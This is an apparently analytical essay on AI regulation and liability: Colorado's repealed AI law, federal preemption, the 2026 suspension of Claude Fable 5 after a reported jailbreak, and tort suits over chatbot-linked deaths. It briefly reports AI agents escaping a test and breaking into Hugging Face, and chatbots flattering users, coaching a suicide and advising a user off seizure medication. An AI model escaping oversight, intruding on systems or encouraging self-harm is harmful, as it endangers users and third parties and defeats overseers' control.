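Some rules become outdated faster than others. A threshold based on computing power or a particular benchmark may be out of date within a year or two, while a duty to report a break-in within 72 hours works about as well for next year's models as for this year's.

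Legislators can also delegate the details that go out of date fastest. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold, although the European Parliament and the member states' governments have at least three months to object. Changing rules is harder for American federal agencies, which normally have to publish a proposed rule, collect and answer public comments, justify the final version, and then defend it in court. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes the resulting "ossification", in which agencies find rulemaking so laborious that they leave old rules in place or turn to guidance and informal enforcement. These are faster but less transparent, and give elected politicians less control.

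### Colorado's repealed law

Colorado legislators passed an AI law quickly and then could not keep it. According to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, argued in 2024 that legislators should act at once because AI was evolving faster than they could write policy. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill that May but publicly invited changes to it, according to LexBlog. Companies were supposed to comply from February 2026, but when a special session in August 2025 failed to produce agreement on revisions, legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026.

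xAI, the developer of the Grok model, sued on 9 April 2026. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out its arguments. The company said that preventing "algorithmic discrimination" would require it to retrain or constrain Grok to express Colorado's view of fairness, in violation of its right to free speech. It also objected that a model affecting even one Colorado resident would fall under the law, wherever the developer had built it.

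The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued that companies could comply only by taking race and sex into account in ways the Constitution forbids. *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (Tech Times, 2026) describes the move as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law.

Three days later, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. Legislators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May and passed it within eight days, by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. The law instead relies mainly on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and an opportunity for human review.

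The law was undone in five weeks, but the lawsuit in which a company and the federal government challenged it may have hastened a change that was coming anyway. No court ruled on their constitutional arguments, and Colorado's attorney general had agreed to the hold. LexBlog notes that the state was already trying to rewrite the law before President Trump ordered a federal campaign against state AI laws in December 2025. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) adds that the replacement reflects the recommendations of a working group that Polis convened in autumn 2025.

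The long wait between the law's signing and the date its first duties took effect probably mattered more. Businesses need time to prepare for a complicated law, but opponents can use the same time to get it changed, and nobody has yet benefited from it enough to defend it. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems during a similar wait.

Enforcement of the replacement law is also uncertain. The law applies from 1 January 2027, and state officials adopted detailed regulations in late November 2026. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI then had 28 days to ask the court to block the law. Under the court's order, the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after a ruling on that request. The law could therefore apply for weeks or months while no one can punish violations.

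### Preemption and voluntary promises

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported the idea even though 40 attorneys general, including Colorado's, opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a larger bill.

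Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that did not fit a "minimally burdensome" national policy. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Even so, a state may decide that defending a law isn't worth the cost and uncertainty.

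Congress could preempt state AI laws without weakening safety rules if it replaced them with one strong standard. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology industry association, argues that differing state definitions and duties are especially costly for small businesses. But Congress might block state laws before it has put anything adequate in their place. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal made in June.

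*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate at which Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year ban of this kind. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow 512-fold in three years. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but let states keep control of matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

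The White House has also sought promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord covering internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord took far less time than a statute would. It is voluntary, and although Trump called it "morally binding", no court can enforce it as law. Officials might be able to sue a company for deceiving consumers if it tells the public that it is keeping a promise and then breaks it, but they could not stop a company from openly withdrawing.

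### Congress after the 2026 elections

Before November's elections, Congress had done little about AI safety. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance of acting before the vote was almost gone. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) identified only one plausible measure, a relatively weak one on electricity costs.

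The elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027, of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice.

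The majorities are still too small to pass AI laws without Republican help. Ending a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a bill indefinitely, takes 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds majority in both houses (Jones Walker, *AI After The Midterms*, 2026). The election also left Trump's executive order and litigation task force in place. Congress can investigate companies and withhold money from agencies on its own, but a new AI statute will almost certainly need his signature.

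In the month after the vote, members of Congress mainly produced plans. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that partly addresses what data centres cost electricity customers. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have formed a caucus on AI safety, which intends to assess incidents quickly and help write bills. They also report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is revising the FRONTIER Act to preempt only weaker state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill with her, has not yet agreed to the changes. At the start of December, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

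### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Governments can act much faster when they already have the power they need. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about two newly released models, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The letter barred foreign nationals from using them, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

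The letter did not describe the national security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the ban was an overreaction, because it had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the department about the models. The department lifted the 18-day ban on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks.

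This is strong evidence that governments do not always lag behind AI companies. Commerce used export controls, which let it confidentially tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. It did not need a new law or a definition of a safe model.

However, the ban's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one rule the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, while the ban covered nearly all foreigners. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the technology itself is released. People who use Fable receive its answers without ever seeing the weights. On 23 June a customer sued over the ban, but the department lifted it a week later.

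The department also saved time by doing less checking. S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies did not review the order, and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress they did not need to. Without a published explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the suspension prevented serious harm or needlessly inconvenienced customers.

The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a government with broad power to shut down models could use it against companies it dislikes. The libertarian think tank wants a clear threshold for catastrophic risk and a requirement that officials defend any shutdown before a judge. It accepts that strong legal protections would slow the response to a real emergency. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, including its development and internal use, after finding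 "an imminent catastrophic risk". That would be a firmer basis for a shutdown than export law, but officials would have to decide what counts as imminent.

Aviation shows that regulators can move quickly within an established system. In March 2019, American officials grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash. But they had let it keep flying for more than four months after the first crash because they did not yet think the evidence justified grounding it. Emergency powers over AI would also depend on officials having enough evidence to act. They would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way, because no official knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

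### Laws that need less updating

Lawmakers can avoid some of the pacing problem by writing in general terms. A 1914 American statute banned "unfair" methods of competition, and Congress extended it to unfair or deceptive practices in 1938. Officials now use it against internet companies. California's lawsuit against OpenAI likewise relies partly on public nuisance, a centuries-old doctrine.

Dickinson, an American legal scholar, goes further and argues that the law "must not chase" technology, because the general law of injuries, contracts, property and crime can already deal with most of what AI will bring. He says people tend to marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. His examples include the printing press, comic books, film and video games. Legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, while established companies lobby for rules that suit them. Small competitors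 may be unable to comply. The social network Bluesky, for instance, withdrew from Mississippi after the state required social media companies to verify users' ages.

Colorado's experience fits this account fairly well, because legislators passed a detailed law and then abandoned it before learning whether it worked. Dickinson also answers Collingridge by arguing that courts can wait for actual disputes and adjust the law one case at a time, so they don't have to predict much.

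But the technologies in these examples mostly threatened morals, public opinion or the authority of rulers, and a society that reacted too late could usually recover. Medicines are a better comparison for the most dangerous AI systems. Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market because Congress had passed a law specifically about new drugs. Under general injury law alone, the company could have sold the drug until victims began to sue. Dickinson accepts that new laws are sometimes necessary, but he wants them to be rare, modest and general. A short statute requiring developers to report break-ins by their AI agents might meet that test.

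General standards also move some of the delay from legislatures to courts, since a developer may have to wait for a lawsuit to learn what "reasonable care" means for a new kind of agent.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic) propose separating the goals of regulation, which should change slowly, from the methods, which need to change fast. In their "regulatory markets", a government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at banks. To get a licence to act as a regulator, a private firm has to show that its methods achieve that result. The government requires every bank to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but the bank can choose which one.

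Competition would give private regulators a reason to develop better and cheaper methods. One might, for example, build an AI system that continually samples a bank's transactions. If criminals changed their tactics, the regulator could update the system without waiting for new legislation. It could also pay technical staff more than a government agency can and work in several countries at once.

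Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies paid by the banks selling risky mortgage investments gave many of those investments their highest grades. Hadfield and Clark would therefore have the government oversee the private regulators and set rules to protect their integrity. That works best when officials can measure the result. A government can count fraudulent transactions and revoke the licence of a regulator that lets too many through, but it can't use this method for a catastrophe that has never happened. If a private regulator reports that an agent is very unlikely to escape control, officials checking that claim face the same testing problems as before.

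California has adopted a version of the idea in SB 813, which was enacted in 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). As introduced in 2025, the bill would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, whereas Hadfield and Clark would require developers to use a private regulator. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A lenient certifier could therefore have let a dangerous model through and also made it harder for people the model injured to recover damages.

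## Suing after someone has been harmed

A person injured by an AI system can sue without waiting for a licensing scheme or a new statute, because tort law, the law of civil wrongs, covers almost every risky activity by default. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) imagines a company that tests its model's abilities by asking it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages machines around the world. The paper suggests that the company could plausibly be liable under existing American law. A similar escape happened two years later, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face.

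In an ordinary injury claim, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it or sold a defective product, that this caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. Courts developed these requirements for accidents in which an expert could usually point to a careless act or a faulty part. But a chatbot's developer does not choose its words, and no expert can find a faulty part. Most of the evidence on how courts handle this problem comes from lawsuits by families who blame a chatbot for a death.

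### The first chatbot cases

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, in April 2023. He took his own life the following February. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he had become addicted to the app. In October 2024 she sued its developer, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida largely refused to dismiss the case. Her order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) explains that a judge at that stage accepts the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they amount to a plausible claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app had caused the death. The parties settled in January 2026, and The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits*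 (2026) reports that the companies were settling four other cases at the same time.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes seven more suits filed that November over people aged 17 to 48 who had used GPT-4o. OpenAI has admitted that this model was more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) than its predecessors. Batt and Dinçer work for an organisation that helped to bring these suits.

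In February 2026 a San Francisco Superior Court judge placed Raine and eleven other cases under common management and suspended them until a trial judge took over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the request to coordinate the cases, but Adam Raine's father had opposed it.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o designed a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medication and advised her not to tell a doctor. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its consumer app the day after she died. A company spokesman called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that OpenAI had discontinued the model.

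Survivors and victims' families have also sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting.

| Case | Harm | Filed | Main ruling | Status at 1 December 2026 | Months since the harm | Months since filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Suicide, February 2024 | October 2024 | Most claims could proceed (May 2025) | Settled, January 2026 | 22, to settlement | About 15, to settlement |
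| Raine | Suicide, April 2025 | August 2025 | Coordination and suspension (February 2026) | Pending | Nearly 20 | 15 |
| Florida State University suits | Mass shooting, April 2025 | By October 2026 | None reported | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the amended claims | 19 | At least 1 |
| Wan | Death from epilepsy, February 2026 | October 2026 | None reported | Pending | More than 9 | 1 |

### Who is owed a duty of care

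An American company generally owes reasonable care to anyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm. The plaintiff usually only has to show that this general kind of harm was foreseeable, so a model's opacity matters less than one might expect. OpenAI could not have predicted a particular reply, but it knows that people in distress use ChatGPT. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites the company's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people.

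Duty is harder to establish when the victims never used the chatbot. In one of the Florida suits, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it similarly denies having the duty of a psychotherapist, who must sometimes alert the authorities to a patient's credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). Unlike a therapist, who knows a small number of patients well, OpenAI handles billions of messages, but it can scan them automatically.

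### Proving carelessness

A plaintiff who alleges negligence has to identify something that a reasonable developer would have done differently. Hilbert thinks lawyers can do this by tracing the human decisions behind a model. Somebody chose what the training process would reward, which data to use, which safeguards to add and how to respond to reports of harm. For example, if a developer rewards a model for replies that users like, and users like flattery, the developer bears some responsibility for a flattering model even though nobody asked for one.

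The plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market after too little testing and weakened its protections against suicide-related content. A jury can judge those decisions without understanding the model's weights.

After identifying a decision, the plaintiff still has to prove that it was careless. In Shavell's terms, this means showing that the cost of the precaution, *c*, was less than *pH*, the harm it would have prevented on average. For an AI model, *p* may be unknown because nobody tested how much the precaution would have reduced the risk. Hilbert considers existing law sufficient for most AI cases, but lists the difficulty of proving fault inside an opaque model as one of four remaining gaps.

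Courts have sometimes let plaintiffs win without identifying the careless act. In 1944 California's highest court upheld a verdict for a waitress injured when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in her hand. She could not say what the bottler had done wrong, but the court held that the jury could infer negligence because sound bottles do not normally explode.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) proposes extending this kind of reasoning to AI. If a model does something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff's case should reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Hugging Face could then rely on the break-in itself. But the inference of carelessness is weaker than it was for the bottle, because even a very careful developer cannot yet rule out such behaviour.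 The developer could still try to convince the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

### Why it matters whether a chatbot is a product

Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. Strict product liability traditionally applies to products and not to services, so OpenAI has good reason to call ChatGPT a service. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the California cases. In October 2026, OpenAI told the Florida court that ChatGPT was not a product (Field, 2026).

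Conway had taken a middle position in Garcia. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her ruling that Character.AI was a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Commentators disagree about how much she settled. Hilbert believes the court treated an entire chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defendants' point of view, treats the question as still open. Either way, the ruling does not bind California courts.

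If a court decides that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, the plaintiff can still sue for negligence. A ruling that chatbots are products would not help every victim. Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment and the release of open weights among the areas where product liability has limited reach, so product liability would be a poor basis for a claim over the unreleased prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

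### Showing that a safer design was available

Many American states require a plaintiff to show that the maker could reasonably have used a safer design. California gives plaintiffs two easier options. They can argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, as Raine's parents do, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They can also prove that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The second option helps plaintiffs when only the maker has the evidence needed to compare designs.

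No expert witness can write out a better set of weights for a model the way an engineer can draw a stronger fuel tank for a car, so plaintiffs concentrate on features around the model. The lawyers who asked for coordination in California criticised ChatGPT's stored memory of intimate details, its human mannerisms and its tendency to prolong conversations. OpenAI could change or remove some of these features without being able to explain how the model works internally.

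Plaintiffs can also compare versions of a model. Batt and Dinçer report that several of the victims had allegedly used ChatGPT safely until GPT-4o was released. If so, the older model would be evidence that a safer design was possible.

The Wan family makes a similar argument from OpenAI's own rules. The company's Model Spec does not let users override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but it gives less authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed" and could have made its limits on prescription advice equally firm.

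The comparison with copyright shows that OpenAI had a choice, but not that blocking dangerous medical conversations would have worked. A developer can compare a model's output with a database of copyrighted books, but has no equivalent list of dangerous medical conversations. A broad ban would also stop ChatGPT from answering useful questions, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together. A narrower rule against designing a withdrawal schedule for a prescription drug would be easier to defend.

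### Linking the developer's conduct to the injury

The plaintiff has to connect the developer's conduct to the chatbot's words, and those words to the injury. Chat records can be strong evidence for the second connection, but they rarely rule out other explanations. Setzer's therapist, who did not know that he was using Character.AI, attributed his problems to social media. In another case, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, alleges that he had no history of mental health problems. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations bringing that suit, says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

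Statistics showing that a chatbot is dangerous may not be enough for an individual plaintiff to win. Suppose 20 people in a certain group would die by suicide each year without a chatbot, and 30 die with it. The chatbot causes 10 of the 30 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular one is a third. American civil courts normally require plaintiffs to show that their account is more likely true than not. None of the 30 families could win on those figures alone, and the company would pay nothing for the 10 deaths. More generally, if the product multiplies the risk by *r*, the probability that it caused a given death is (*r* − 1)/*r*, which exceeds one half only when *r* is above 2.

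Experts could run experiments to test how the developer's conduct affected what the chatbot said. They might replay a conversation 1,000 times on the original model and 1,000 times with an extra safeguard. If the number of dangerous replies fell from 300 to 20, the safeguard would have prevented about 93% of them. A model's behaviour is in some respects easier to study than a human's, because nobody can rerun a person's life in this way.

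But the plaintiff needs the exact version of the model, with the user's settings and stored memories, and for GPT-4o only OpenAI can supply these. The experiment also becomes less realistic as the conversation goes on, because a different early reply might have led the user to write something else.

An attack by an agent may leave the victim with even less evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. If she does, she may still have to separate the developer's contribution to the harm from what the thief and another company that modified the model contributed.

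### Harm the law does not compensate

Courts readily compensate death and physical injury but are more cautious about psychological harm without physical injury. In a 2025 case about online gambling, a federal court held that product liability in New York requires physical injury, according to Mondaq. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, two of the plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in October 2026, allege that ChatGPT made them psychotic. Such a claim could fail in a state that follows the same rule.

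Negligence law also restricts claims for purely financial loss. This could be a problem for Hugging Face if its main expense was investigating the break-in and replacing stolen credentials. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model acts much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Even that would not help with diffuse harms such as election interference, where any one person would struggle to prove an injury.

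### The developers' defences

In its answer to the lawsuit by Raine's parents, OpenAI attributed his death, to the extent that anything caused it, to his own "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. The company said he had broken its terms of use by discussing suicide. California courts generally divide responsibility between the parties, so a user's misuse may reduce the damages without eliminating them. A jury may also doubt that such use was unforeseeable, since OpenAI itself estimates how many distressed people use ChatGPT.

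The Florida cases against OpenAI involve a crime committed by someone else. OpenAI argued in October that it was not liable for the criminal use of factual information. In November, after the plaintiffs amended their claims, it again asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts increasingly exclude liability for another person's crime only if the crime was unforeseeable. AI companies' public warnings about misuse make it harder for them to claim that a crime was unforeseeable. But judges have sometimes protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, so states may differ in how they treat AI developers.

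Character Technologies and Google also argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech barred Garcia's claims. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, Legal Newsline reports. Hilbert describes a scholarly argument that speakers normally know what they are saying but a developer does not know what its model will write, which might support Conway's caution. The opposing argument is that users have a right to receive the words, whoever or whatever composed them.

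A higher court might accept that argument. It would then be very important to separate a chatbot's design from its words, which would be difficult in a suicide case because the words themselves may have caused the harm.

Section 230 of a 1996 American statute protects online services from being held liable as publishers of information that someone else provides. This defence fits AI developers poorly because a chatbot generates its own replies. Even social media companies, which mostly carry other people's posts, have had difficulty using it. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes a California jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a minor. In June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content she saw. Meta expects to win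 on appeal.

### Laws that make claims easier to prove

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, removes one possible defence. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 makes only a modest change because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame other people. None of the defences that OpenAI has reportedly used in these cases depends on the claim that its AI acted autonomously. The law would matter more if Hugging Face sued, since OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its agents had acted on their own.

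The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets.

If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

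Another presumption addresses opaque models more directly. If a claimant still finds it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, even after receiving the company's evidence, she only has to show that this is likely. This applies especially when the difficulty comes from technical complexity. The company then has to rebut the presumption. A European family with a case like the Wans' might therefore not need to explain why the model gave the advice.

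The directive still has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, so it would not have helped Hugging Face, which is a company. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss. A company that is sued may escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. Negligence claims remain under national law, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal to make them easier to prove.

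### Discovery

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law suits frontier AI because the models are so general. The same model may act as an adviser one day and an agent the next, and a court can ask in each case whether its developer took reasonable care. Negligence law also takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. Many legal scholars preferred other forms of liability, but much of their work predates these models.

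Van der Merwe and colleagues also argue that companies may find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single agency. They add that complying with regulations usually does not protect a careless company from a lawsuit, so liability gives developers a reason to take precautions that officials have not thought of.

A lawsuit can also provide information through discovery, the stage at which each side can require the other to produce documents and testimony. In 1999 the lawyer Rob Bilott sued the chemical company DuPont on behalf of a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying. DuPont had to hand over more than 100,000 pages, which showed that it had known for years about risks from PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. Bilott passed the evidence to the Environmental Protection Agency in 2001. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the agency's claims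 that the company had withheld information.

Discovery in the social media cases has had a similar effect. Filings unsealed in November 2025 described an internal Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta buried the results, while Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) points out that even a defendant that wins may first have to disclose its design decisions and internal tests.

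The chatbot cases have not yet produced a comparable public revelation. The California order of February 2026 barred motions to compel discovery while the cases were suspended, although the parties still had to discuss existing disputes over documents. Garcia settled, and settlements usually stop discovery and may keep its results confidential. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that most viable claims settle before judgment, so courts have few chances to clarify the law.

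### Changes in conduct and the time they take

Lawsuits can change a company's behaviour before any verdict. Character.AI ended open-ended conversations for users under 18 in November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after Raine's parents filed their case. Legislators and regulators were also pressing both companies, so the suits were probably only part of the reason for these changes.

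A much larger example is the August 2026 settlement between Meta and state attorneys general over social media's effects on teenagers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) calls it a landmark. Such a settlement can require a company to change its products as well as pay money. The Meta settlement came 34 months after dozens of states sued in October 2023, and nearly five years after attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram.

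Private plaintiffs waited about as long for a trial. Tech Justice Law (2026) reports that, in a group of cases going back to 2021, jury selection for the first trial began in January 2026. The judge had made her main early ruling on Section 230 in October 2023, 27 months earlier. If the ChatGPT cases received a similar ruling in December 2026 and then took as long to reach trial, the first jury would hear evidence in March 2029, three years after GPT-4o left the consumer app.

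The jury's findings could still affect newer models that behave like the one in the case. A company expecting such a verdict may act long before it arrives, but a developer may also wait and see. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like Garcia's might offer plaintiffs false hope. He also thought it possible that lawyers would "overrun and extinguish" the AI industry. With so few final judgments, companies have little basis for estimating their liability, aside from the question of whether they could afford to pay it.

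Liability can also discourage safety research. Meta's study could embarrass the company in court only because Meta had done the research. An AI developer that measures how often its model encourages delusions creates evidence for future plaintiffs, while one that never checks can more easily say it did not know. A court can treat the failure to investigate as negligence, but the plaintiff first has to show what an investigation would have found.

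This problem leads Ramakrishnan to call liability on its own "in certain respects perverse", because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. He does not believe that judges or legislators can fully solve it by changing liability rules, so he wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate the risks before anyone is hurt.

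## When fines and damages are smaller than the harm

Economists describe deterrence as a price on risk, because a company can treat the damages it might owe as a cost of doing business. If that price matches the harm the company should expect to cause, it saves money by taking every precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. If the price is too low, a company that cares only about profit will take too few precautions.

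For a given kind of disaster, the payment a company should expect is

*p* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*)

Here *p* is the probability of the disaster. As before, *q* is the chance of having to pay, *H* is the harm and *A* is the company's assets.

A hypothetical company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage, and the victims would have a 50% chance of winning in court. The expected loss to society is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion a year. The company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected payment is 1% × 50% × $100 billion, or $0.5 billion a year. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a twentieth of what the risk warrants. A precaution that cost $1 billion a year and halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected damage a year but save the company only $250 million.

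Making lawsuits easier to win would not help much. Even if the victims were certain to win, the company's limited assets would keep its expected payment to $1 billion a year, a tenth of the expected loss. Judges may also widen the gap between what the company pays and the harm it causes. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair or undesirable.

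The company also acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be too low. If it believes the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, its expected payment falls to $50 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the most enthusiastic developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, while more realistic companies hold back.

In the extreme case, a disaster leaves nobody alive to sue. Then *q* and the expected payment are both zero, however large the harm. The company's managers would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful, but the threat of damages adds nothing to that reason. A penalty can add to it only if it is imposed before the disaster.

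### How much a developer can lose

Some developers are worth far more than the invented company. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If the invented company were worth that much, its assets would exceed the harm, and its expected payment would rise to $5 billion a year.

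But most of that value rests on investors' forecasts of future profits, and a trillion-dollar disaster would destroy much of it before any victim could collect. Cash is a safer guide to what victims might receive. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's funds before the sale at $131 billion. Anthropic then sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026), and Khaleej Times reports a further private sale of $26 billion. The total is about $236 billion, less than a quarter of the harm in the example, and Anthropic has promised much of its money to suppliers of computing power.

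The prospect of losing market value can still deter a company, even if victims never receive that value. Shareholders who could lose $1.5 trillion have good reason to want the company to be careful, whether or not a court would find it liable. The largest developers may therefore be less reckless than one would expect from their cash alone. This reasoning does not apply to a small company with little to lose, or to one that expects to fail unless it takes a big risk.

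### Liability rules for a company that could go bankrupt

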